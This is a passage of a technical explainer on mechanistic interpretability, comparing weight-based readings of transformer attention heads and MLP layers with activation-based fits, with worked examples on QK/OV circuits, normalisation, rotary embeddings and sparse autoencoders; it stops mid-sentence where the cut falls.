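# Reading what attention heads and MLP layers compute from their weights, and fitting it from their activations

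## Two ways to find out what a part of a transformer computes

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Within its stack of layers, attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers, transform the information at each position separately. Training adjusts the weights, which are the numbers inside these parts, until the predictions are good. Nobody chooses what a particular head should do, so researchers have to examine the trained model to find out. This field is called mechanistic interpretability. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared the work to turning a compiled program back into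 readable source code.

A researcher can take the weights of one part of a transformer and use algebra to derive what that part does to its input. The researcher can also run the transformer on sample text, record the part's inputs and outputs, and fit a simpler function to them. The two methods can give different answers, even for a part as simple as a two-by-two matrix.

### From text to prediction

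A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. A table called the token embedding holds one vector for each entry, and each position in the text starts with its token's vector.

Each attention head and MLP layer then takes the current vectors as input and adds its output to them. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally that this stream is the only channel between components, and that its state after any layer equals the starting vector plus everything the components have added so far. A 70-million-parameter model from the open Pythia family has 6 layers with 8 heads each and a stream 512 numbers wide. Its final vector at each position is therefore a sum of 55 terms: the embedding, 48 head outputs and 6 MLP outputs.

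An attention head begins by scoring every position up to and including the current one. With $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$, the score of position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices and $d_h$ is the head's own width, often 64 or 128. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one: scores of 2 and 0, for instance, become about 0.88 and 0.12. The head then passes the vectors through its value and output matrices and adds them up in those proportions:

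$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ determines the attention scores and is called the QK circuit. The product $W_O W_V$, called the OV circuit, determines what a position contributes once the head attends to it.

An MLP layer multiplies the vector at one position by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by an output matrix:

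$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\; g(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

The outputs of $g$ are the activations of the layer's neurons, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The classic choice for $g$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many newer models use a gated version of the layer, which computes two linear maps of the input, applies a nonlinear function to one of them, and multiplies the two results elementwise (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024, *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*). A bilinear layer is a gated layer without the nonlinear function.

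Most models also rescale the vector before a component receives it. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, common in newer models, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The step is not linear because the divisor depends on the input. Researchers who work from weights usually fold the fixed part into the neighbouring matrices and treat the rest as an unknown factor. Elhage and colleagues write that the merger holds "up to a variable scaling". *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 and Pythia normalise before each block, while the open model families OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 normalise after it.

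After the last layer, the network normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one direction for each vocabulary entry. The result is one score per token, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that every logit is a sum because the last vector is a sum, so one can calculate each component's direct contribution to a logit, with the scale of the final normalisation held fixed.

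Some of the newest large models complicate this picture. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes models in which each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, of which only some run for a given token. These models also widen the residual stream into several parallel streams, four in the 43-layer version that *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examines. The update becomes

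$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l)$$

where $X_l$ holds the parallel streams, $F_l$ is the layer, and $A_l$, $B_l$ and $C_l$ are small matrices that mix the streams on the way in, along and out. The network computes these mixing matrices partly from the input. Each layer still takes in and gives out vectors of the usual width, so it still makes sense to ask what function it computes. But the path from one layer to another now changes with the text, and the weights of the two layers no longer settle how they connect.

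### Reading an operator and fitting one

The operator of an attention head or MLP layer is the function it computes from input to output. Reading means deriving all or part of the operator from the component's parameters, without running the component on data. Fitting means estimating the operator by training or regressing a simpler function on recorded inputs and outputs. The more common terms in the literature are weight-based and activation-based interpretability, which *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses in studying a model that matches images with text. "Activation-based" is broader than "fitting" because it also covers work that only notes which inputs make a neuron respond.

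Suppose a component receives two numbers and stores two matrices, with nothing between them:

$$W_{\text{in}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Reading it takes one multiplication:

$$M = W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{in}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input (1, 0) gives (2, 0), the input (0, 1) gives (1, 3), and every other case follows from these.

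To fit the same component, the researcher records its inputs and outputs as it runs, without using the stored matrices. If the input (1, 1) produces (3, 3) and the input (1, 2) produces (4, 6), these pairs give four equations for the four unknown entries of a matrix. Only $M$ solves them, so in this case fitting gives exactly the same matrix as reading the weights.

The two methods can give different answers if every recorded input has two equal entries. Suppose the inputs (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) give (3, 3), (6, 6) and (9, 9). The component appears to multiply every input by 3, and that guess fits the data perfectly, but so does any matrix whose rows each sum to 3. For the input (1, 0), the guess predicts (3, 0), but the component returns (2, 0). Recording more inputs with equal entries would not reveal the mistake.

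Reading the weights is easy here only because no other operation comes between the two matrices. With a ReLU there, as in an ordinary MLP layer, the component computes $W_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}x)$. On (1, 1) and (1, 2) both hidden numbers are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing and a fit to these two samples still yields $M$. On (−1, 0) the hidden numbers are −1 and 0, so the ReLU outputs two zeros and the component outputs (0, 0), whereas $M$ gives (−2, 0). The fit is therefore wrong on this input, and a researcher who multiplies the stored matrices and forgets the ReLU makes the same error. Keeping the ReLU gives the exact formula, but that formula amounts to a different matrix for each combination of hidden numbers that are on or off. Two neurons have four possible combinations, and each additional neuron doubles the number.

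### Coverage, nonlinearity and unobserved inputs

Reading the linear component's weights gives a result that holds for every pair of input numbers. A fit is directly supported only at the sampled inputs, and it extends to others only as far as its assumed form is right. If the component really is linear, two well-chosen points are enough to determine its output for every pair. Samples of language cover very little of the input space. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences, so even 8 billion recorded positions, the number in a well-known 2023 study, would include less than 0.01% of them.

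Nonlinearity complicates both procedures. A head has a softmax, an MLP layer has its function $g$, and both usually sit next to a normalisation step. A researcher reading the weights can keep these nonlinearities in full and give up on a short summary, or hold them fixed and get a summary that is valid under that condition. A researcher fitting the activations does not have to handle each one separately, because the function chosen for the fit absorbs them all, but the result may describe an average over the sample that is not true of any single input.

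*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) counts a network's decision-making as understood if knowledge of its mechanisms lets one predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. A fit can make wrong predictions on inputs that nobody observed, and the data used for the fit won't show the failure, as with the component that seemed to multiply by three. Reading has a different weakness. A component's weights determine what it would do to any vector, but they don't show which vectors it actually receives, so a reading may give a prominent place to a connection that no real text uses.

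### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Even an exact operator is of little use if we cannot tell what its inputs represent. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that each appear to represent one recognisable property of the input, such as gender or the plural. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that features are hard to define satisfactorily, and they work with several provisional definitions. Many neurons do not correspond to a single feature. For example, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

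Superposition is the leading explanation. A network may store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely active, it began to store the others as well. Five directions spaced evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 produces a false signal of about 0.31, called interference, on each of its neighbours. A small negative bias followed by a ReLU removes this interference if few features are active together, which is why rarity helps.

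A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the overlap. It is a small network that takes in an activation vector $x$, turns it into a much longer list of feature activations $f$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from the list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training penalises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and the total size of $f$. The second penalty keeps $f$ sparse. The columns of $W_d$ are the feature directions. Bricken and colleagues trained such networks on 8 billion activation samples from one MLP layer with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 features in detail. Researchers have since applied the method to much larger models. Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses, contains sparse autoencoders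 and related tools for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

A sparse autoencoder is fitted to data but does not fit an operator, because it reconstructs its own input. It describes what is present at one place in the network, but not what any component does with it. The features it finds also depend on the training data and the random starting point. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations had one. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point had a large set of features in common, but the rest differed, and longer training did not remove the difference.

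### From weights to activations, and partly back

Early circuit research, which traced how small groups of components work together, looked at weights. Elhage and colleagues (2021) explained networks of one or two attention layers largely by multiplying out their matrices, but left MLP layers aside because they had had much less success with them. Bricken and colleagues (2023) gave MLP layers as a reason for turning to activations. They argued that once a one-layer model contains an MLP layer with a ReLU, one can no longer rewrite the network without its hidden states, and has to decompose the activations instead. Sparse dictionaries then became the most popular tool for doing this, and by early 2025 Sharkey and colleagues observed that the field paid little attention to how weights produce the structure it was finding. Superposition, in which features share dimensions, had meanwhile given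 researchers another reason to be wary of weights. It creates interference weights, connections that exist only because of this sharing and don't help the model. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that their team began tracing the network's behaviour on one example at a time mainly to avoid these weights. Interest in weights has since revived. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies networks trained so that most weights are zero, and reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can each be explained individually, far more than in ordinary dense networks.

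Many current methods mix the two procedures, and a label such as "weight-based" can hide this. It is safer to ask of each method which of its parts come from weights and which from data. A good test case is the work of Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, which builds on transcoders, sparse substitutes for MLP layers that learn to predict a layer's output from its input. The influence of an earlier transcoder feature on a later one, at token $t$, is a product of two factors:

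$$a_{\text{early}}(t) \cdot (d_{\text{early}} \cdot e_{\text{late}})$$

Here $a$ is the earlier feature's activation, $d$ is the direction that feature writes to the stream, and $e$ is the direction to which the later feature responds. The activation comes from running the model on text. The other factor is the same for every input, but it still depends on recorded activations, because $d$ and $e$ are weights that the transcoder learned from them. A different sample of activations could have produced different directions.

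WeightLens, a procedure from Golimblevskaia and colleagues, uses these fixed factors to guess which tokens activate a feature. It compares the feature's input direction with the embedding table and with the output directions of earlier features, and keeps only connections that are much stronger than the rest. It then runs the candidate tokens through the model and discards those that don't activate the feature. It includes this check because many features depend on context, and a connection that looks strong in the weights does not always hold when the model runs.

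In their language-model experiments, Pearce and colleagues compute the interactions inside a bilinear layer exactly from the original weights, and trace them between features found by sparse autoencoders. The calculation is exact for any choice of directions, but the choice itself depends on a sample of text.

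## What the weights say exactly about an attention head

Reading the weights explains more about attention heads than about any other part of a transformer. A head has only two nonlinear steps, its softmax and the normalisation of its input. The rest is matrix multiplication and addition, which algebra can rearrange without changing the result. Elhage and colleagues set out this rearrangement in 2021 for models without MLP layers, and most later work on heads starts from it.

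### Two matrices per head

In the usual description, a head computes a value vector $W_V x_j$ for each position, mixes these vectors in the proportions $A_{ij}$, and then multiplies the result by $W_O$. Multiplying by $W_O$ before the mixing would give the same result, so we can merge $W_O$ and $W_V$ into a single OV matrix, $W_O W_V$. Elhage and colleagues write the head's output as $h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\,x$, where $\otimes$ means that the attention pattern $A$ acts across positions and the OV matrix acts on the vector at each position separately.

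The QK matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ is also a product of two weight matrices. A head takes the dot product of a query $W_Q x_i$ and a key $W_K x_j$, which equals $x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j$. This expression is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed.

These products have a fixed meaning that the four separate matrices lack. Li (2026) points out in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* that multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix $M$ and $W_K$ by the inverse of $M^\top$ leaves every score unchanged. Training could therefore have reached different entries in $W_Q$ with the same QK matrix.

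The products also have low rank. In a model with a stream 768 numbers wide and heads 64 wide, the OV matrix is 768 by 768 but has a rank of at most 64. A source vector can therefore change in at least 704 independent directions without changing what the head copies from it. This holds for every input, and we can establish it without running the model on any text.

### From tokens to logits

If an earlier component writes to the residual stream through $W_{\text{out}}$ and a later one reads from it through $W_{\text{in}}$, the direct effect of the first on the second is the product $W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}$. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of this product virtual weights. They connect any two layers, however far apart, but a large virtual weight does not necessarily affect the model's behaviour.

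In a small enough model, the same multiplication gives the full map from tokens to predictions. The simplest case is a model with no layers, only an embedding $W_E$ and an unembedding $W_U$. Its logits are $W_U W_E$ applied to the current token, so the best it can do is learn bigram statistics, which describe which token tends to follow which. For example, "Barack" is often followed by "Obama".

Now add one layer of attention heads. Write $t_j$ for the token at position $j$, as a vector with a single 1 in a list as long as the vocabulary. Leaving normalisation and position aside, the logits at position $i$ are

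$$W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\big(W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\big)\, t_j$$

This is the path expansion. Each term follows one route from an input token to the output. The first goes straight down the stream, and each of the others passes through one head. The heads' scores expand too:

$$s^h_{ij} = \frac{t_i^\top \big(W_E^\top (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^h W_E\big)\, t_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The two bracketed products have one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. An entry in the QK table is the score with which one token attends to another, and an entry in the OV table is the change in one token's logit when the head attends fully to another token. With 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied typically have a dozen heads, and therefore 24 such tables.

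Together, the tables describe patterns that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, in which a source token somewhere earlier in the text and the current token jointly make some next token more likely. For example, an earlier "keep" and a current "in" favour "mind". Their lists of the largest entries include many kinds of sensible patterns. Some involve tokenization. A tokenizer may store " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". When the current token is "R", some heads attend back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

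The tables also show mistakes that the head makes. If a head favours both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the QK table links "keep" to "in" and "at", the OV table links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and no entry joins all three tokens. Reading the weights is attractive partly because a researcher can predict such an error before seeing any text in which it occurs.

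Even so, 2.5 billion entries are a poor explanation. Elhage and colleagues compare this kind of understanding to that of a very large linear regression or database, where nothing is mysterious but there is too much to hold in one's head. They also warn that an entry may be near zero only because another head already performs the same function. In larger models, a single behaviour can be split across several heads, in which case no single head's tables contain it.

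### A test for copying

Nobody can read through the full tables, so summary numbers help. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect copying, in which attending to a token raises that token's own logit. A nonzero vector $v$ is an eigenvector of the OV table $M$ if $Mv = \lambda v$ for some number $\lambda$, called its eigenvalue. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to the combination of tokens that $v$ represents raises the logits of the same combination. A random matrix should have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so mostly positive eigenvalues suggest copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models were copying heads, which matched what they saw in the table entries.

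The calculation takes little compute. $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so a 64-by-64 matrix can replace the 50,000-by-50,000 table.

The test can mislead, as the paper acknowledges. Here is a small table that passes it:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 4 \\ -2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 3, both positive, but attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1, as the first column shows. The eigenvalues and the diagonal entries have the same sum, here 4, so positive eigenvalues guarantee copying on average over the vocabulary but not for every token. The algebra is exact, but calling the head a "copying head" because the eigenvalues are positive is an interpretation.

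### Heads that feed other heads

With a second layer, heads can work on the output of other heads. Let $e_i$ be the token embedding at position $i$ and $u_i$ what the first layer added there. A second-layer head with QK matrix $W$ then computes, up to the constant $\sqrt{d_h}$,

$$(e_i + u_i)^\top W (e_j + u_j) = e_i^\top W e_j + u_i^\top W e_j + e_i^\top W u_j + u_i^\top W u_j$$

The first term compares plain tokens, as in a one-layer model. The second includes an earlier head's contribution to the query, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition. The third includes an earlier head's contribution to the key, which is K-composition, and the fourth includes both. V-composition instead affects what the head moves, because the second head copies something that the first head had already copied. The pair then behaves like one "virtual head" with attention pattern $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ and OV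 matrix $W_{OV}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}$. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 9,504 possible virtual heads of this kind, one for each pair of heads in different layers.

K-composition explains the best-known mechanism found by reading weights, the induction head, which continues a sequence that has already appeared. Suppose a text contains "Dursley", split into "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "D", "urs" again. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it, so it writes information about "urs" at the position of the first "ley". In the second layer, the induction head's query at the new "urs" matches that information in the key of "ley", so the head attends to "ley" and raises its logit.

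If this account is right, the product that carries a token through the first head and into the second head's key should match each token with itself, and the second head's OV table should copy. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, both matrices had strongly positive eigenvalues for the induction heads, which is consistent with these predictions. They then tested the hypothesis they had formed from reading the weights by running the model on random tokens repeated three times. This was an unusually hard test because the input was so unlike the training text, and the heads still attended to the predicted positions.

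To find which heads compose at all, Elhage and colleagues measured the size of the connecting product. For K-composition the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. Their original diagram showed K-composition with a single earlier head and little else. A bug in their software had in fact computed a narrower quantity, one especially sensitive to induction. The corrected diagram kept the main finding but showed more composition, including two induction heads that also depend on a head attending to the last several tokens. Li later found the measure useful in pretrained models, where it picked out the expected previous-token head for every induction head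 tested.

None of these products alone gives the second layer's output, because the trace $u_j$ depends on the first layer's attention pattern, which a softmax computes.

### Where the softmax gets in the way

Suppose the current token attends to an earlier token A with a score of 2 and to itself with a score of 0. Softmax exponentiates the scores, giving 7.4 and 1, and divides by their sum, so A gets 7.4/8.4 = 0.88 of the attention. If A's entry in the OV table raises the logit of some next token by 3, A adds about 2.6 to that logit. If a third token, C, appears anywhere earlier in the text with a score of 4, its exponential is 54.6, and A's share falls to 7.4/63.0 = 0.12. A then adds 0.35 to the logit, although its own entries have not changed.

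Let C and the current token have no effect of their own on this next token. The head then behaves as follows:

| Earlier tokens present | Attention to A | Logits added |
|---|---|---|
| neither A nor C | none | 0 |
| A | 0.88 | 2.6 |
| C | none | 0 |
| A and C | 0.12 | 0.35 |

No sum of skip-trigrams can produce this table, because in a sum A would contribute the same amount whether or not C was present. Giving C a weight of −2.3 would correct the last row but change the third row from 0 to −2.3. A sum also fails when a token repeats. A second copy of A raises the total attention to A from 0.88 to 0.94, so the first copy adds 2.6 logits and the second only about 0.2.

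This is the main objection to describing a one-layer model as an ensemble of bigrams and skip-trigrams, as Elhage and colleagues did. They concede in a footnote that the attention pattern depends on every earlier token, but this dependence matters more than a footnote suggests. If C occurs mainly in program code, the head hardly uses A's entry in code but uses it freely elsewhere. To learn this, one needs the other entries as well as A's, and must know which tokens tend to occur together. The comparison with a linear regression is also too generous, because a softmax makes the terms compete instead of just adding them up.

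A good deal of the framework survives the objection. The path expansion is still exact for every text if the softmax stays in the formula, and the two tables contain everything the formula needs. The tables also support some exact statements about single entries. The ratio of the attention that two tokens receive from the same position is

$$\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = e^{\,s_{ij} - s_{ik}}$$

which involves no other token. In the example, A receives 7.4 times as much attention as the current token whether C is there or not. The OV entry of 3 is likewise exact per unit of attention, so A can add anything from 0 to 3 logits and can never subtract any. The formula for the ratio also explains a warning in the paper that QK entries are not comparable between different current tokens: adding the same number to all of one token's scores changes nothing.

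Elhage and colleagues also freeze the attention. They run the model on a text, record all the attention patterns, and then treat them as constants. The logits become a linear function of the tokens, and each path makes a definite contribution to them. This is exact for the recorded text, but the patterns come from data, so the method combines reading the weights with running the model. They used a version of this method to test whether virtual heads mattered in their two-layer model. By feeding recorded head outputs back in over repeated runs, they removed the paths that pass through two heads by V-composition, and the loss barely changed.

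How close a trained one-layer model comes to a sum of skip-trigrams therefore depends on how often strong competitors such as C appear in real text, so it has to be measured rather than derived from the algebra.

### The scale that normalisation leaves behind

Layer normalisation is a smaller problem, and researchers have made more progress on it. Subtracting the mean and applying the learned scale are both multiplications by fixed matrices, which fold into the head's own matrices. The learned shift folds into the biases. Only the division by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the incoming vector, can't be folded in.

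With $\tilde W_{QK}$ for the QK matrix after this folding, and with the biases left out, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top \tilde W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j \sqrt{d_h}}$$

The weights still determine the sign of the score but no longer its size. The same factor $\sigma_i$ applies to all scores at position $i$, so it makes attention sharper or flatter. Halving it would turn scores of 2 and 0 into 4 and 0, and raise the larger share of attention from 0.88 to 0.98. The factor $\sigma_j$ changes the score of one source position and the length of the vector that the head copies from there.

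In the first layer this is not a problem, because the stream holds only token embeddings and each has a known $\sigma$. Elhage and colleagues normalise the embedding table in advance. In later layers, $\sigma$ depends on everything that earlier components have written, so each component slightly affects how the outputs of all the others are scaled. The usual remedy is to record $\sigma$ on a given text and hold it fixed.

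Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how inaccurate this remedy can be. For each attention head of GPT-2 small, they calculated the direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the final scale held fixed. They then subtracted the head's output before the final normalisation, let the scale adjust, and recorded the change in the logit. Over 1,000 passages, the two values differed by 49% of the average effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. The fixed-scale contributions still add up to the logit, but they poorly predict how it would change if the head's direct contribution were removed.

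The same researchers then removed the cause of the problem by replacing $\sigma$ with a constant, its average over the text. They did this one normalisation step at a time and trained the model a little after each replacement, because changing all the steps at once would have ruined the model. The method worked on all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On held-out web text, the largest model's loss was 0.025 higher than that of a copy with the same extra training and its normalisation intact. The gap for the smallest was 0.067, and longer training did not close it. In the altered small model, the 49% discrepancy fell to zero, as the algebra requires.

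The result shows that GPT-2 can do without the division, but it does not make readings of the original GPT-2 exact, because the altered models differ internally. The vector at the first position is almost ten times as long as the others in the original models but not in the altered ones. The altered models are also overconfident, partly because certain neurons that regulate confidence act through the final normalisation and have no effect without it. The largest altered model failed badly on a few passages, which raised its average loss on a broad collection of text to 130, against 2.4 for the original, although the median passage was nearly unaffected. It failed because a constant fitted to one kind of text did not work on another, and the average returned to normal after passages with tokens that never occur in the web text used for training were removed.

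In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) fade out the normalisation steps together instead of one by one, and can do this during a model's initial training. In language models of 1 to 30 million parameters trained on simple stories, removing every step but the last raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. The last step is harder to remove, they explain, because once a model ranks the correct token first, it can lower its loss just by making all its logits larger, and the final normalisation prevents this. Without it, the logits kept growing until the researchers added a penalty on the scale. On the broad text collection where the earlier method had produced a loss of 130, their versions of the largest GPT-2 had a loss of 2.5 with the last step and 2.7 without it. Their experiments do not cover training at the scale of billions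 of parameters.

One can also replace the softmax. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) trained a model of GPT-2's size with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear and gives many positions exactly zero attention, and then removed all 25 normalisation steps, which raised the loss by 0.009. Under sparsemax, the attention a token receives still depends on the other tokens, so in the example above, A's attention would drop from 1 to 0 when C appears. But a solver can now check every case. After replacing one head with a short symbolic program, Somani proved that a small circuit for closing quotation marks gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in a declared set. This guarantee is strong, but it applies only to a specially built model and a short list of inputs.

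### A different matrix for every distance

The description so far leaves out token position. Elhage and colleagues left it out too, partly because models handle it in several ways. In older models such as GPT-2, each position has its own vector, which the model adds to the token embedding. Each head still has a single QK matrix, which compares positions exactly as it compares tokens. Most current models use rotary position embedding instead. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 among them.

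Rotary embedding divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. When the head takes the dot product, only the difference between the two angles matters. *AdaRoPE* (2026) gives the resulting score as

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top R_{j-i}\, W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

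where $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation for the distance between the tokens. It sits between the two matrices, and so the head has a separate QK matrix for every distance. The plain product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is correct only for a token attending to itself.

The plain product can miss the entire score. In a two-dimensional head that rotates queries and keys by one radian per token, a query of (1, 0) and a key of (0, 1) have a plain product of 0 because they are at right angles. This suggests that the head neither favors nor disfavors the key. With the rotation included, the score is 0.84 when the key is one token back, 0.91 at two tokens back and 0.14 at three.

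Reading is still possible, but it takes more work. For distance $\Delta = j - i$, the QK matrix is

$$M_\Delta = \sum_f \big[\cos(\Delta\theta_f)\, C_f + \sin(\Delta\theta_f)\, S_f\big]$$

where $\theta_f$ is the speed of pair $f$, and $C_f$ and $S_f$ are fixed matrices that one can compute from $W_Q$ and $W_K$. A head 128 numbers wide has 64 pairs, so 128 fixed matrices determine its scores at all distances. Li rebuilt scores from such a decomposition and matched the model's own to about one part in a million at ordinary numerical precision. What has gone is the single table. Written out over the vocabulary for 2,048 distances, it would have about five trillion entries.

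The plain product remains a good approximation for pairs that rotate slowly. With the usual settings, the fastest pair turns once in about six tokens, but the slowest pair in a 128-wide head turns less than seven degrees over a thousand tokens, so its cosine stays above 0.99. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) cites evidence that Gemma 7B uses the fast pairs to attend to particular positions and the slow ones to carry meaning. If that holds generally, the plain product should work better for heads that match content than for heads that attend by position. The same paper notes that theoretical accounts of the induction head had left out rotary embedding, although an induction head depends on another head that finds the previous token.

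The usual reading, the plain product, leaves out the matrices $S_f$ because all the sines are zero at distance zero. But a head needs these matrices to treat "one token before" differently from "one token after". Li set them to zero in one head at a time, in two Pythia models and in Llama 3 8B, and measured how well each model continued repeated random sequences. In each model, the most damaging change was to one of the two heads that attend most strongly to the previous token. It raised the loss on this task from 0.52 to 2.24 in the 410-million-parameter Pythia and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama. In 92% to 99% of heads, the change made almost no difference to the loss.

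The discarded part can also help find heads that attend to the previous token. In the three rotary models, the share of a head's rotating weights that lies in $S_f$ correlated at 0.42 to 0.53 with its measured tendency to attend to the previous token. Correlations of that size can shorten a list of candidates but don't identify a particular head. In models without rotary embedding, the same calculation with made-up pairs showed no such correlation.

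*RoVE* (2026) points out that rotary embedding changes only the attention pattern, and that the OV matrix $W_O W_V$ is the same at every distance between tokens. Tables of what a head writes are therefore as good in a rotary model as in any other.

Engineers have met the same QK problem in the memory-saving attention that DeepSeek introduced. Merging the query and key matrices in advance is useful there, but *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) explains that a rotation between them prevents it. DeepSeek therefore split each query and key in two and rotated only one part. *Tucker Attention* (2026) describes the resulting score as the sum of a semantic term and a rotated term. *Grouped Value Attention* (2026), which adopts this design, shows that the unrotated term still merges into a single matrix. Such a head has one QK matrix that is valid at all distances,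 plus a smaller family that varies with distance. The rotated term can still depend on meaning as well as position, because the model computes the rotated part from the token's vector too.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues attack that mixing directly. They show that under rotary embedding each pair contributes

$$\mu_q\,\mu_k \cos\!\big((j-i)\,\theta + \phi_k - \phi_q\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the length of an arrow and $\phi$ its angle before rotation. Both come from content, so what a token is affects the distance at which it matches best. Their alternative removes $\phi_k$ and $\phi_q$, and on a task that requires finding the character a given number of places from another, it raised accuracy from 11% to 95%. It would help a reader of weights less than one might hope. To keep the lengths positive, the method passes every query and key entry through a nonlinear function first, and after that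 no QK matrix exists at any distance.

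## Why ordinary MLP layers resist reading and bilinear ones do not

An attention head's weight matrices can be multiplied together to give a pair of tables. An MLP layer's two matrices can't be combined this way, because the layer applies a nonlinear function to every neuron between them. A similar table for an MLP layer would hold, for every pair of input features, one number for how much the pair adds to an output beyond what each feature adds alone. In an ordinary MLP layer, no such fixed number exists.

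One neuron is enough to show why. Let it compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 1)$. To measure the interaction of $x_1$ and $x_2$, take the output when both are 1, subtract the two outputs when only one of them is 1, and add back the output when both are 0:

| $x_3$ | both 1 | only $x_1$ | only $x_2$ | both 0 | interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
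| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The entry for $x_1$ and $x_2$ would have to be 1 for some values of $x_3$ and 0 for others. Adding a table for triples of inputs would help, but its entries would depend on a fourth input in the same way. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, observe that nonlinear activations typically introduce interactions of all orders.

Calculus gives the general condition. For a neuron $g(w \cdot x)$, the local interaction between inputs $i$ and $j$ is the mixed second derivative

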